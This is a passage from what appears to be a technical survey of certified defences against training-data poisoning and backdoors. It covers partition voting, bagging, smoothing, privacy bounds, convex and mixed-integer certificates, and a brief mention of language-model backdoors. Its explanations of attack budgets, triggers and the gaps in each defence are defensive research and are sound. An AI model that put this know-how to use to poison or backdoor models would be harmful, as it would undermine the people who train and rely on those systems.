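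*Sever* applies this idea to the gradients of the training loss. The defender trains a model, computes each point's gradient and finds the direction in which the gradients vary most, which is the top singular vector of a matrix with one row per point. Points with unusually large components in that direction are suspicious, so the defender removes some of them and trains again. The filter misses a poisoned point with zero hinge loss because its gradient is zero, but for the same reason the point isn't changing the model's parameters.

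*Sever* relaxes the norm bound on the data, requiring instead that the gradients of the clean points have variance at most σ² in every direction. The gradient of the clean loss at the final model then has norm at most a constant times σ√ε, plus the error of the base learner. For a convex loss and a bounded θ, a small gradient implies a nearly optimal loss. For a neural network, it implies only that the model is near some stationary point, which may be a bad local minimum.

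On a spam dataset with 1% corrupted data, *Sever* had a test error of 7.4%, compared with 13.4% to 20.5% for the other defences and 3% without corruption. On a drug-design dataset with 10% corruption, its mean squared error was 1.42, compared with 1.51 to 2.33 for the others and 1.23 without corruption. These errors were measured against particular attacks. Steinhardt and colleagues say the bounds in earlier work on robust estimation describe asymptotic performance and don't give good numerical guarantees for a concrete dataset.

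Poison may also leave little trace in the quantities a defender examines. Granziol analyses kernel ridge regression, a model of very wide neural networks, with a cluster of mislabelled points at a distance r from the input the attacker wants to change. For one common kernel with length scale ℓ, the poison raises the curvature of the loss at that input by

(r²/ℓ⁴) × (change in the prediction)²

If r is a tenth of ℓ and ℓ = 1, an attack that changes the prediction by 1 adds a curvature of only 0.01. In a linear model, the curvature grows with the effect of the attack, however close the points are. This result suggests that intuitions from linear models can fail for networks, but it doesn't refute the guarantee in *Sever*, which uses a different diagnostic. Granziol's defence, a penalty on the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, weakened the poison but always lowered the test accuracy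 too.

### Splitting the data and taking a vote

Another approach is to change the learner so that no training point can have much influence, whatever its norm and whether or not the loss is convex. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) divides the training data into separate parts, trains one classifier on each and combines their predictions by vote.

A hash function assigns each labelled point to a part of the training set using only that point. Adding or deleting a point therefore leaves the others where they were and affects only one classifier. The proof makes the worst-case assumption that a single poisoned point completely controls this classifier's vote. It requires neither convexity nor a filter, but training must be deterministic, because otherwise the votes of the other classifiers might change too.

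Suppose a defender splits the 60,000 training images of MNIST, with all ten digits, into 600 parts of about 100 images each. For some test image, 384 classifiers vote for 7, 168 vote for 1, and the other 48 votes go to other digits. Each poisoned point can move at most one vote from 7 to 1. If ties go to the smaller digit, the prediction remains 7 as long as

384 − m > 168 + m

so m can be at most 107. No attacker who inserts or deletes up to 107 images can change this prediction. Replacing an image counts as one deletion and one insertion, which may affect two parts, so the guarantee covers 53 replacements.

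The defender can compute this number from the data they received, even if those data are poisoned. If the received data differ from the clean data by at most 107 insertions or deletions, training on the clean data would have produced the same prediction. To compute the 2017 certificate, the defender needs the clean data without the poison.

The vote also certifies something different. *Generalizing randomized smoothing for pointwise-certified defenses to data poisoning attacks* (Rosenfeld, 2020) notes that a wrong prediction would have been wrong even without the poisoning. Researchers therefore usually report certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly and for which the certificate covers the stated budget. No attack within that budget can push accuracy on this test set below the certified accuracy, and this bound does not depend on the approximations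 in steps (i) and (iii).

Levine and Feizi certified at least half of the MNIST test images against more than 500 inserted images, or about 0.8% of the training set. On CIFAR-10, the number was nine images out of 50,000. Even a unanimous vote can tolerate the loss of only half the classifiers, so certifying against 500 insertions takes at least 1,000 classifiers, trained on an average of at most 60 images each. A classifier can learn something about digits from that many images, but it needs far more to learn about photographs.

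This trade-off may be unavoidable. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes that if a learner needs at least n₀ clean examples to predict accurately, no defence with N training examples can tolerate more than a constant multiple of N/n₀ poisoned ones. If the conjecture is true, the partition vote is optimal up to a constant factor, provided it uses the most data-efficient learner available. More data-efficient learners would then improve robustness, because the defender could split the same data into more parts.

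The vote also protects against backdoors, unlike a bound on average loss. Within the certified budget, the poisoned ensemble gives a triggered image the same label the clean ensemble would have. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) points out that this helps only if the trigger does not fool a model trained on clean data. But protecting against the 250 documents that Souly and colleagues found were enough to plant a backdoor would require at least 500 separately trained models.

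### Making better use of each example

Since each classifier sees so little data, Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022), in *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation*, train several classifiers on each example. They split the data into smaller parts and give each part to a fixed set of classifiers. A poisoned point then affects several votes, but the total number of votes grows in proportion. The attacker can no longer choose the affected classifiers one by one, and gains less from poisoning a part if one of its classifiers already votes for the runner-up. The certificate accounts for this, so it can be stronger.

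Jia, Cao and Gong (2020), in *Intrinsic Certified Robustness of Bagging against Data Poisoning Attacks*, use random samples instead of fixed parts. In bagging, each classifier trains on a "bag" of b examples drawn from the n training examples, possibly with repetition. If the attacker replaces m examples, the probability that a bag contains at least one of them is

q = 1 − (1 − m/n)^b

The winner's vote share can fall by at most q and the runner-up's can rise by at most q, so the prediction is safe if the winner leads by more than 2q. In the example above, the vote shares were 0.64 and 0.28, a lead of 0.36. With bags of 100 images from 60,000, that lead is large enough for up to 118 replaced images. This is slightly more than the 107 votes the attacker could change before, because several poisoned images sometimes land in the same bag.

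These vote shares are averages over all possible bags, which a defender can only estimate by training many classifiers, so the certificate holds only with high probability. Jia and colleagues reached a certified accuracy of 91.1% on MNIST against 100 modified, deleted or inserted images. They also proved that their threshold cannot be improved without assumptions about the base learner.

Certified accuracy can still understate robustness, because it assumes a separate attack on each test image. An attacker with five points may be able to change either of two predictions, but not both if they depend on different classifiers. Chen, Li and colleagues (2022), in *On Collective Robustness of Bagging Against Data Poisoning*, therefore compute the largest number of predictions that one attack can change. This is an integer program, like the one for text attacks, so it can become slow to solve for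 large test sets. They also replace random sampling with a hash-based rule that controls how many bags each poisoned example can enter.

### Adding noise to the labels

Bagging is a special case of randomised smoothing, which takes a majority vote over a model's predictions on many noisy versions of its input. Researchers originally added noise to the test image, to protect the prediction against small changes to the image. Rosenfeld, Winston and colleagues (2020), in *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing*, treat the whole training set as part of the input and add noise to its labels.

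Suppose there are two classes and the learner flips each label with probability 0.4 before training. If an attacker has flipped one label, that label is correct in 40% of the noisy training sets instead of 60%. The attack can therefore change the vote share of a class by at most 0.2. For three flipped labels, adding up the positive differences in probability over the eight possible label combinations gives a limit of 0.296, about half of the 0.6 from adding three single-flip limits. A prediction with more than 79.6% of the vote is then safe from any three flips. More noise lowers this limit but makes the labels harder to learn from.

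A reliable estimate of the vote would normally require thousands of training runs. Rosenfeld avoids them by fitting a least-squares classifier on fixed features. The prediction for a test point is then a weighted sum of the training labels, with weights that don't depend on the labels. The defender computes the weights once and bounds the effect of the noise with a formula instead of sampling, so the certificate is deterministic.

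On the MNIST ones and sevens, this classifier had a certified accuracy of 75% with 4% of the labels flipped. At that level, an undefended neural network did worse than random guessing. The certificate doesn't cover an attacker who also changes the images. But when the attacker can only flip labels, the defender can learn the features from the images alone, and the attacker cannot influence them.

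### Limiting influence through privacy

Differential privacy was designed to hide whether a particular person's record is in a dataset, and it too limits the influence of each example. A randomised learner is private with parameter τ if adding or removing one record changes the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most e^τ. For m poisoned points, the factor is e^(τm), so for any non-negative loss

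expected loss after poisoning ≤ e^(τm) × expected loss without poisoning

The expectation is over the learner's own randomness. If τ = 0.1 and the clean error is 3%, ten poisoned points can raise the expected error to at most 8.2%. With 30 points, the limit is 60%, which is too weak to be a useful guarantee. Ma, Zhu and Hsu (2019), in *Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners*, also found, in theory and experiments, that private learners resist a small number of poisoned examples but become vulnerable when there are enough of them.

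Like the 2017 certificate, this bound concerns the average loss, but it requires neither a convex loss nor a filter as long as the learner is private. However, making a learner private usually requires similar restrictions. One of the two methods Ma and colleagues attacked, output perturbation, adds noise to the trained weights. The defender chooses the amount of noise based on how far one example can move those weights, and the standard analysis bounds this movement by assuming a convex loss and inputs of bounded length. Private training methods for neural networks instead cap the length of each example's gradient.

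### Combining bags and noise

A certificate based on bagging alone assumes that one poisoned example ruins every bag that contains it. This is too pessimistic if the attacker can only make small changes to each example, because noise can hide such changes. Rose and Oprea (2026), in *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences*, combine bagging with noise on the features, the labels and the test input. They set separate limits on the number of training examples the attacker can alter, the size of each change and the size of the trigger in the test input. The attacker can replace training examples but not insert or delete them.

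The difficulty is comparing the noisy training sets that result from clean and poisoned data. With n examples and bags of size b, there are n^b possible bags, each with its own noise distribution, so an exact comparison is usually infeasible. Rose and Oprea bound the difference with f-divergences. For a convex function f with f(1) = 0, the f-divergence between two distributions P and Q is

D_f(P‖Q) = the average over Q of f(P/Q)

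where P/Q is the ratio of the probabilities that P and Q give to an outcome. With f(u) = ½|u − 1|, the result is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q give to the same event.

Because f-divergences are convex, the divergence between two mixtures is at most the average divergence between their matching components. Under the kinds of noise they study, the bound for each bag depends only on how many altered examples it contains, so the n^b bags fall into just b + 1 groups. Suppose an attacker changes 100 of the 60,000 MNIST images by a distance of at most 1 each, and the learner uses bags of 100 images and Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.5. For a bag with s altered images, the total variation distance is at most 2Φ(√s) − 1, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution:

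| Altered images in the bag | Share of bags | Largest difference |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 84.6% | 0 |
| 1 | 14.1% | 0.68 |
| 2 | 1.2% | 0.84 |
| 3 or more | 0.1% | at most 1 |

The weighted average is about 0.107. Bagging without noise gives 0.154, because every bag with an altered image then counts as fully corrupted. Adding noise thus lowers the lead required for a certificate from 0.31 to 0.21, although it may also reduce the actual lead.

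The last step is a small convex program that finds the smallest lead the winner can have among all vote shares whose divergence from the observed shares is within the limits. If the winner is still ahead, the prediction is safe. This is again a convex relaxation, because the set of distributions within the limits is convex and contains every distribution the attacker can produce. Rose and Oprea use a family of divergences instead of total variation alone, which gives stronger certificates. For pure bagging, they exactly recover Jia and colleagues' certificate for replaced examples.

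In backdoor experiments on the MNIST ones and sevens, the attacker could change each poisoned training image and the test image by a distance of 1, enough to turn one pixel from black to white. With 2% of the training images poisoned, the certified accuracy was over 45%. RAB, an earlier method that adds noise to the full training set without sampling, certified practically nothing beyond 0.5%. At 2% poison, 87% of the bags of 100 images contain at least one poisoned image, so bagging alone could not have certified anything with bags of this size.

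Unlike the partition vote's guarantee, this backdoor guarantee ensures that adding the trigger to an image doesn't change the prediction, even if the trigger would fool a clean model. However, it requires a norm bound on the attacker's changes, and its advantage shrinks quickly as the bound grows. For attacks without a trigger on MNIST, the certificate was much stronger than that of plain bagging when each change was limited to 1, but almost the same when the limit was 2. Adding a white patch of three by three pixels to a black background is already a change of 3.

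Adding noise to the labels helped only on two-class tasks. On the ones and sevens, it extended the certificates to cover changes to 3.5% of the training images, but with ten classes plain bagging did better. Rose and Oprea explain that an image remains recognisable when each pixel is slightly noisy, whereas the label is the learner's only information about what the image shows.

### What each certificate costs

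The results below come from different tasks and threat models, so they do not form a ranking:

| Method | What it guarantees | Models to train | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steinhardt and colleagues | Average loss, approximately | One SVM | Error of at most 7% on ones and sevens with 30% poison and an oracle filter |
| Levine and Feizi | Single predictions | One per part | At least 50% of MNIST images against over 500 insertions (0.8%) |
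| Jia and colleagues | Single predictions, with high probability | Many, on random bags | 91.1% certified accuracy on MNIST against 100 changes (0.17%) |
| Rosenfeld | Single predictions, against label flips | One least-squares fit | 75% certified accuracy on ones and sevens with 4% of labels flipped |
| Rose and Oprea | Single predictions, including small triggers, with high probability | 10,000 for MNIST, 1,000 for CIFAR-10 | Over 45% certified accuracy on ones and sevens with 2% poison |

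Training takes somewhat less computation than the number of models suggests, because each model trains on little data. A partition uses the same total amount of training data as a single model. With 10,000 bags of 100 images, the classifiers process a million images per pass, about 77 times the full set of ones and sevens. At prediction time, however, every classifier has to run on every input.

The loss of clean accuracy is harder to avoid. Smaller parts, smaller bags and stronger noise all reduce the attacker's influence by withholding information from the learner. Rose and Oprea found that, without an attack, plain bagging was always more accurate than bagging with noise. A defender should also compare certified accuracy with that of a trivial rule. A classifier that labels every image a one is right about half the time on the ones and sevens, and poisoning cannot change its predictions.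 The 45% accuracy that Rose and Oprea certified at 2% poison is below that level, while the 75% that Rosenfeld reports against label flips is well above it.

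## Can relaxation certify the trained model itself?

Voting and smoothing replace an ordinary learner with hundreds or thousands of models. A defender who wants to keep a single ordinary model needs a bound on what that model does after training on poisoned data. The minimax loss M is only a substitute for this bound, because it counts the loss on the poisoned points as damage. Several recent methods write the training procedure into the attacker's problem as constraints, then relax only the constraints that make the problem hard.

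### Replacing training with an equation

Costa and colleagues do this for logistic regression, where the attacker maximises the clean training loss by choosing the features of the poisoned points, each between 0 and 1. For each training point, write t_i = −y_i⟨θ, x_i⟩, which is positive when the model misclassifies the point. The logistic loss is then the softplus function

φ(t) = log(1 + e^t)

Its slope, φ′(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)), is the sigmoid, which rises from 0 to 1 as t increases. The learner minimises the sum of φ(t_i) over all clean and poisoned points plus a penalty λ‖θ‖². At the minimum the gradient is zero, so

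2λθ = Σ φ′(t_i) y_i x_i

Only one θ satisfies this equation, so the equation can replace the training step in the attacker's problem without approximation. The result, called a single-level reformulation, is an ordinary optimisation problem over θ and the poisoned features.

The new problem is still hard because the sigmoid is neither convex nor concave, the slopes multiply the unknown features, and the attacker maximises a convex function of θ, which can have many local maxima.

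### Removing the sigmoid

To get rid of the sigmoid, Costa and colleagues use the convex conjugate of the softplus function. The conjugate of φ is

φ*(a) = max over t of [a·t − φ(t)] = a log a + (1 − a) log(1 − a), for a between 0 and 1

By this definition, φ(t) + φ*(a) − a·t is never negative, and it is zero only when a is the slope of φ at t. At t = 0, for example, the loss is 0.693 and the slope is 0.5. For a = 0.5, the conjugate is −0.693, so the sum is zero. For a = 0.8, the conjugate is −0.500, so the sum is 0.193. We can therefore test whether a is the correct slope by checking whether the sum is zero, without evaluating the sigmoid.

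Now give each training point its own variable a_i in place of the slope. The optimality condition becomes

2λθ = Σ a_i y_i x_i

On its own this is too permissive, since the a_i could be any numbers between 0 and 1. But taking the inner product of both sides with θ shows that Σ a_i t_i = −2λ‖θ‖², so the gaps of all the points add up to

Σ [φ(t_i) + φ*(a_i)] + 2λ‖θ‖²

Costa and colleagues require this sum to be at most zero. No gap can be negative, so every gap must be zero and every a_i must equal the true slope. The requirement is convex because φ, φ* and the squared length are all convex.

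For a single training point with x = 1 and y = 1, and with λ = 0.25, the optimality condition gives θ = 2a, which allows any weight from 0 to 2. At a = 0.5 the sum of the gaps is 0.313 − 0.693 + 0.5 = 0.12, so the new requirement rules this value out. It leaves only a ≈ 0.337, which gives θ ≈ 0.675, the weight training would produce.

The requirement can also be stated in terms of duality. The learner's training problem has a dual, whose value is −Σ φ*(a_i) − λ‖θ‖². The sum of the gaps is the difference between the training objective and this dual value, and the two are equal only at the minimum. Duality therefore ensures here that the model is the one training finds, whereas the 2017 method uses it to remove the inner minimisation by letting the attacker move last.

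When all the gaps are zero, the clean loss can also be written as

−Σ φ*(a_i) over the clean points − Σ [φ(t_i) + φ*(a_i)] over the poisoned points − 2λ‖θ‖²

This expression is concave, so an attacker who maximises it over a convex set cannot get stuck at a lower maximum.

### Relaxing the products

The optimality condition still multiplies the unknown slope of each poisoned point by its unknown features. Costa and colleagues treat the product h = a·x as a new variable. Since each feature lies between 0 and 1, each entry of h lies between 0 and a, and the condition becomes linear in h. The difficulty moves to one equation per poisoned point:

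a·t = −y⟨θ, h⟩

These equations contain the only non-convex terms left, namely the products a·t and θ_j·h_j.

The standard relaxation of a product w = u·v is the McCormick envelope, the smallest convex set that contains the graph of the product over given ranges of u and v. It consists of four linear inequalities. For u between 0 and 1 and v between −2 and 2, they are

w ≥ −2u, w ≥ v + 2u − 2, w ≤ 2u, w ≤ v − 2u + 2

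At u = 0.5 and v = 0 the true product is 0, but the inequalities allow any value from −1 to 1. At u = 0 or u = 1 they allow only the true product. The largest possible error is a quarter of the product of the two ranges' widths, here (1 × 4)/4 = 1.

A solver can reduce this error by splitting a range in two and treating each half as a separate problem. Halving the range of v reduces the largest error to 0.5. After each split, the solver takes the higher of the two upper bounds and discards any part whose upper bound is below the loss of an attack it has already found. This procedure, called spatial branch-and-bound, would eventually find the worst case to within a tolerance, but the number of parts can grow exponentially.

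The envelope requires finite ranges, which Costa and colleagues derive from the penalty, since it limits the length of θ. These ranges are wide. On Biopsy, a breast-cancer dataset, the possible scores ⟨θ, x⟩ of a poisoned point span 56.5 units, and a spans almost the whole range from 0 to 1. Before any splitting, the relaxed value of a single product a·t can therefore be off by up to 14, while the best attack at a 5% budget produces a total loss of only 45.6.

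### What the solver could prove

The experiments cover eight datasets with 64 to 1,380 clean training points and budgets of 5%, 10%, 15% and 20%, which makes 32 cases. The open-source solver SCIP had one hour for each. Costa and colleagues also derived a bound that needs no solver. A model with zero weights has a loss of log 2 on every point, and the trained model's total loss cannot be higher, so the clean loss is at most log 2 times the number of clean and poisoned points. (Their formula subtracts a usually tiny amount for the loss on the poison.)

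With the direct version, which keeps the sigmoids, SCIP never improved on this analytic bound, which was 4.2% to 227% higher than the loss of the best attack found. With the convex version, SCIP improved on the bound in all 32 cases, and the gaps ranged from 4.2% to 78.3%. No run proved that an attack was optimal.

The table below shows the results at a budget of 5%. The last column gives the limit on training errors implied by the convex bound, since every misclassified point has a loss of at least log 2.

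| Dataset | Best attack | Analytic bound | Convex bound | Gap | Clean points possibly misclassified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biopsy (breast cancer) | 45.6 | 149.0 | 73.8 | 62% | 52% |
| Smarket (share prices) | 262.0 | 273.1 | 272.9 | 4% | 100% |
| fgl (types of glass) | 33.4 | 46.4 | 36.4 | 9% | 82% |
| College (private or public) | 102.5 | 170.5 | 126.1 | 23% | 78% |
| OJ (brand choice) | 150.4 | 233.6 | 180.4 | 20% | 81% |
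| Banknote (forgeries) | 210.0 | 300.1 | 248.6 | 18% | 87% |
| Ionosphere (radar) | 52.9 | 76.9 | 62.5 | 18% | 85% |
| Spambase (spam) | 913.0 | 1,004.4 | 967.4 | 6% | 100% |

A certificate can have a small gap and still not be useful. Smarket has the smallest gap, but only because its features hardly predict the label and the clean model is right 51% of the time. On Biopsy, the bound allows the model to misclassify half of the clean training points, whereas the attacks lowered its test accuracy by an average of 1.4 percentage points. At a budget of 20%, Biopsy is the only dataset where the bound rules out a completely wrong model.

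The attacks reduced test accuracy by 26 percentage points on Spambase at 5% poisoning and by 29 points on Banknote at 20%. Without an outlier filter, a poisoned point could combine feature values that never occur together in real data.

Costa and colleagues computed tighter ranges by solving additional convex problems, but the convex bounds hardly changed. The ranges of the clean points' scores narrowed to between 5% and 38% of their original width, while the ranges for the poisoned points, which appear in the relaxed products, stayed the same in 24 of the 32 cases.

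These results have two limitations. The convex version keeps every slope at least 10⁻⁸ away from 0 and 1 for numerical reasons, so its bounds apply to a slightly restricted attacker. The comparison also omits the minimum of the dual upper bound U over all θ (with the penalty included), which would take little computation to find. The analytic bound is essentially U at θ = 0, so minimising over θ could only lower it, and would give a fairer test of how much the hour of branch-and-bound achieves.

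### When the loss on the poison is real damage

In some applications the poisoned points do count toward the error that matters, and then the swap of maximum and minimum bounds the actual harm. Sato, Aumüller and Matsui (2026) study one such case, the learned index, in *Mathematical Foundations of Poisoning Attacks on Linear Regression over Cumulative Distribution Functions*. A database keeps its keys in sorted order, and a learned index fits a straight line that predicts a key's position from its value. The larger the prediction error, the longer the search around the predicted position takes. An attacker can insert keys that make the line fit badly. The database must also store the inserted keys, so the average squared error includes them.

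Inserting a key also raises the position of every larger key by one, so the poison changes the labels of the clean data. This makes the best attack hard to characterise. For the keys 2, 11, 13, 19, 32, 36 and 39, an earlier greedy method inserts 12 and then 10, but Sato and colleagues show that inserting 37 and 38 does more damage.

Computing the upper bound takes two steps. The first relaxes the attacker's constraints by allowing duplicate keys, including copies of existing ones. The best relaxed attack provably uses only copies of existing keys, so the attacker only chooses how many copies to make of each. The second step lets the attacker respond to the slope of the line. For any positive slope, the worst response puts all the copies on one key or divides them between the smallest and the largest key, so the number of candidate attacks grows only linearly with the number of keys and copies.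 Each candidate's error is a quadratic function of the slope, and the bound is the minimum over slopes of the largest candidate error.

Across 3,000 test cases, the bound averaged 1.03 times the error caused by the greedy attack and never exceeded 1.25 times. In smaller cases, where Sato and colleagues could compute the best attack exactly, the bound exceeded that attack's error by at most 9.2%. So the greedy attack is nearly optimal, though not always the best. Poisoning at 20% did moderate harm, slowing searches by a factor of up to 1.6. These bounds are much tighter than those for logistic regression, but they depend on a model with a single feature, where the worst attacks have a simple form.

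### Following every possible training run

Neural network training rarely reaches a true minimum, so an optimality condition doesn't determine which model training will produce. *Abstract Gradient Training* (Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues, 2025) follows the training steps instead. It starts from the known initial parameters and, after each update, computes a set that contains every parameter vector the attacker could have caused. If all models in the final set give a test input the correct label, no attack within the budget can change that prediction. The set may also contain parameters that no attack can produce, so the method may fail to certify a prediction that is safe, but any certificate it gives is still valid.

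The simplest such set is an interval for each parameter. To find the possible gradients, the method propagates intervals through the network. If a weight lies between 0.8 and 1.2 and its input between 1 and 2, their product lies between 0.8 and 2.4. The same arithmetic, applied backwards from the loss, gives intervals for the gradients. Each operation takes at most about four times as much computation as the ordinary one.

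The next step is to average the gradients over a batch, the group of training points used in one update. The attacker may change a limited number of points by a bounded amount, remove them, or replace them with arbitrary ones. An arbitrary point can have an arbitrarily large gradient, so against replacement the learner has to clip every entry of every gradient to the range from −κ to κ. For a batch of b points of which the attacker replaces up to m, the lowest possible average gradient is

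(the sum of the b − m smallest lower limits − mκ)/b

and the highest possible average follows in the same way from the largest upper limits.

The one-feature example shows how the interval grows. There are 100 clean points with yx = 1, and the attacker may replace ten of them. The learner uses the hinge loss, processes all 100 points in every update, clips gradients at κ = 1 and multiplies each step by 0.4. At θ = 0 every clean point has a gradient of −1. The average gradient is therefore at least (−90 − 10)/100 = −1 and at most (−90 + 10)/100 = −0.8, and the new weight lies between 0.32 and 0.40. The first six updates give these intervals:

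| Update | Average gradient | Interval for θ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 to −0.8 | 0.32 to 0.40 |
| 2 | −1 to −0.8 | 0.64 to 0.80 |
| 3 | −1 to −0.8 | 0.96 to 1.20 |
| 4 | −1 to 0.1 | 0.92 to 1.60 |
| 5 | −1 to 0.1 | 0.88 to 2.00 |
| 6 | −1 to 0.1 | 0.84 to 2.40 |

The interval starts to widen quickly after the third update, because it then includes weights on both sides of 1. A clean point's gradient is −1 at weights below 1 and zero at weights above 1. Interval arithmetic combines the highest weight, 1.20, with the steepest gradient, although that gradient occurs only at weights below 1. The true weight after the fourth update cannot exceed 1.40.

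Every clean point is classified correctly as long as θ is positive. The lower end of the interval falls by 0.04 per update and reaches zero at update 27, where the certificate fails. But no attack of this size can push θ below 0.96 after the third update. When θ is below 1, the 90 remaining clean points outweigh the ten poisoned ones and θ rises. When θ is above 1, the poison can lower it by only 0.04 per update. The certificate therefore fails because the bounds accumulate error, which grows with longer training.

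Intervals introduce further error when the model has several parameters, because they bound each parameter separately. Suppose a batch has two points with gradients (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the attacker may remove one of them. The average gradient is then (1, 0), (0, 1) or, if the attacker removes neither, (0.5, 0.5). The intervals also allow (0, 0) and (1, 1), which would require removing a different point for each parameter. More precise sets, such as polytopes with slanted faces, can exclude such combinations, but each update then requires solving optimisation problems.

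The certificate applies to one initialisation, one order of the training data and one set of settings such as the learning rate. The method allows the attacker to poison m points in every batch, but it certifies a budget of only m points for the whole dataset, since all of the attacker's points might land in the same batch. If the MNIST ones and sevens are split into batches of 100, tolerating ten poisoned images per batch guarantees protection against only ten images out of 13,007, or 0.08%. Sosnin and colleagues note that if the attacker can't control the order of the data, a defender can bound the probability that too many poisoned points share a batch and so certify a larger budget with high probability.

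Within these limits, the approach removes two of the main restrictions of the 2017 certificate. It requires neither a convex loss nor a learner that finds the minimum, because it follows the updates the learner makes. It could also strengthen a partition vote, because bounds on a classifier's parameters might show that its vote would not change even if its part of the data contained a poisoned point.

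### Solving the whole problem exactly

*Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues, 2026) avoids the accumulated error by putting the entire training run into one optimisation problem. The method is meant to be both sound, meaning that every guarantee it gives is true, and complete, meaning that it can confirm every true guarantee. The interval method is sound but not complete. In the example above, it fails to confirm after update 27 that the clean points are safe.

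A yes-or-no variable for each training point indicates whether the attacker modified it, and a constraint limits how many points can be modified. Other constraints describe every prediction, gradient and update during training, and the predictions on the test set. The objective is the number of test errors. Many constraints multiply two unknowns, such as a weight and a poisoned feature, so the problem is a mixed-integer quadratically constrained program.

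Yes-or-no variables also handle functions with kinks. Suppose z = max(0, u), where u lies between −3 and 5. With a variable s that is either 0 or 1, four linear constraints describe this exactly:

z ≥ 0, z ≥ u, z ≤ 5s, z ≤ u + 3(1 − s)

The constraints force z = u when s = 1 and z = 0 when s = 0. To obtain an upper bound, the solver first lets s take fractional values. At u = 1 and s = 0.5, the constraints allow z to be anything from 1 to 2.5 instead of exactly 1. The numbers 3 and 5 in the constraints come from the range of u, so a narrower range gives a tighter starting bound.

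Each feasible solution the solver finds is an actual attack, and the solver's upper bound is a valid certificate even if time runs out before the bound matches the best attack found.

The cases solved so far are small. All of the experiments train a single linear layer:

- **Iris:** 80 training points with four features, where the attacker replaces eight points and the learner makes 16 updates.
- **Halfmoons:** 100 points with nine features, where the attacker flips labels. Within an hour, the solver proved optimality only for up to five flips.
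- **Diabetes:** a regression task with 320 points and ten features, where the attacker changes 50 labels by up to 0.5 each. The best attack made the training loss oscillate instead of settling down.

Trying every combination of five label flips on Halfmoons would take 75 million training runs. A fast computer could do that for a model this small, so the exact program does not yet solve label-flipping problems far beyond the reach of brute force. Its advantage is greater when the attacker can also choose features, because there are then infinitely many possible attacks.

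Sosnin and colleagues report that existing incomplete methods certified a test accuracy of 0% in all of these settings. They attribute this to the datasets being smaller than those in earlier work. One poisoned point is a larger share of a small dataset, so it has more influence on each update. The result shows that relaxations can lose a great deal of information, but it doesn't measure how well they do on larger datasets.

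The program is simpler when the attacker flips labels to change the prediction for one test point. Gupta and colleagues look for the linear classifier that gives the point the attacker's chosen label and disagrees with as few training labels as possible. This takes one yes-or-no variable per training label. For larger datasets, they split the training data into parts, solve each part separately and add up the results. The total is a lower bound on the number of flips needed, because each part can use a different classifier, while a real model must use the same one for all the data.

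In a dataset of handwritten digits, a linear classifier could read one 0 as a 4 after an attacker changed just two of several thousand labels. However, the definition behind this result requires the classifier to fit every training label, including the flipped ones. A learner that tolerates some training errors, as most SVMs do, might change its prediction after fewer flips than the lower bound.

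### Wide networks as kernel machines

Encoding every training step of a neural network soon takes too much computation, but there is a shortcut for very wide networks. As the number of units per layer grows, each weight needs to move less during training, and the network behaves more like a linear model whose features are the gradients of its output at the initial weights. The inner product of these features for two inputs x and x′ is the neural tangent kernel, K(x, x′). In the limit of infinite width (with suitable scaling and small training steps), the kernel stays constant during training, and training the network amounts to training a kernel machine.

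If the learner uses the hinge loss and a penalty on the weights, the kernel machine is an SVM. Its dual problem assigns each training point a number α_i between 0 and C, where C sets how heavily training errors count. The prediction for an input x is the sign of

f(x) = Σ α_j y_j K(x_j, x)

At the optimum, a training point with α_i = 0 has y_i f(x_i) ≥ 1, a point with α_i = C has y_i f(x_i) ≤ 1, and a point with 0 < α_i < C has y_i f(x_i) = 1. A few binary variables per training point can record which case applies.

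If the attacker only flips labels, the problem becomes a linear program with some integer variables. The kernel doesn't depend on the labels, so its values are constants. Each remaining product, such as α_j y_j, has a factor that is either −1 or +1. The McCormick envelope is exact when one factor is at an endpoint of its range, so it introduces no error here. With C = 1, α = 0.3 and y = −1, for instance, the four inequalities allow only the value −0.3. Solving the program therefore gives the worst set of flips exactly. The program's size depends on the number of training points, not on the number of weights in the network.

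An attacker who changes inputs also changes the kernel values, which become unknowns that multiply the α_j. Because both factors are continuous, the defender has to relax the products and may no longer obtain the exact worst case.

Sabanayagam and colleagues apply the kernel approach to graph neural networks, which classify the nodes of a graph, such as articles linked by citations. According to Sosnin and colleagues, the certificates are sound and complete against label poisoning for the kernel model, but the kernel describes the neural network exactly only at infinite width. A real network may make different predictions, so a proof that no set of label flips changes the kernel model's prediction is good evidence about the real network, but not a guarantee.

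The methods protect against different attackers, and their results come from different tasks:

| Method | What the attacker can do | How tight the bound is | Scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, Costa and colleagues | Add points with prescribed labels and any features from 0 to 1 | 4.2% to 78.3% above the best attack found | 64 to 1,380 clean points, up to 57 features |
| Learned index, Sato and colleagues | Insert keys between the smallest and largest | At most 25% above the greedy attack | One feature, near-linear running time |
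| Interval training bounds, Sosnin and colleagues, 2025 | Change, remove or replace a limited number of points | Loosens with each update; incomplete methods certified 0% on the small datasets above | Neural networks, at a small multiple of the usual computation |
| Exact program, Sosnin and colleagues, 2026 | Change or replace a limited number of points | Exact if the solver finishes | Linear models, 80 to 320 points |
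| Kernel certificate, Sabanayagam and colleagues | Flip labels | Exact for an infinitely wide network | Grows with the number of training points, not the number of weights |

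## What if the attacker adapts while the model is learning?

Many systems keep learning after deployment, for example from user ratings. An attacker can then watch how the model responds to each poisoned point before choosing the next.

Steinhardt and colleagues use an online learning algorithm to compute a bound at the design stage, but the learner they protect trains once on a complete dataset. In this section, the learner itself is online, meaning it receives one point at a time and updates the model after each.

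### When a filter protects an online learner

Suppose the learner fits a logistic regression by online gradient descent with a fixed step size η. A point (x, y) that passes the filter changes the weights to

θ + η · yx / (1 + e^(y⟨θ, x⟩))

Every accepted point therefore moves the weights in the direction of yx, and the attacker can only use the directions the filter leaves open.

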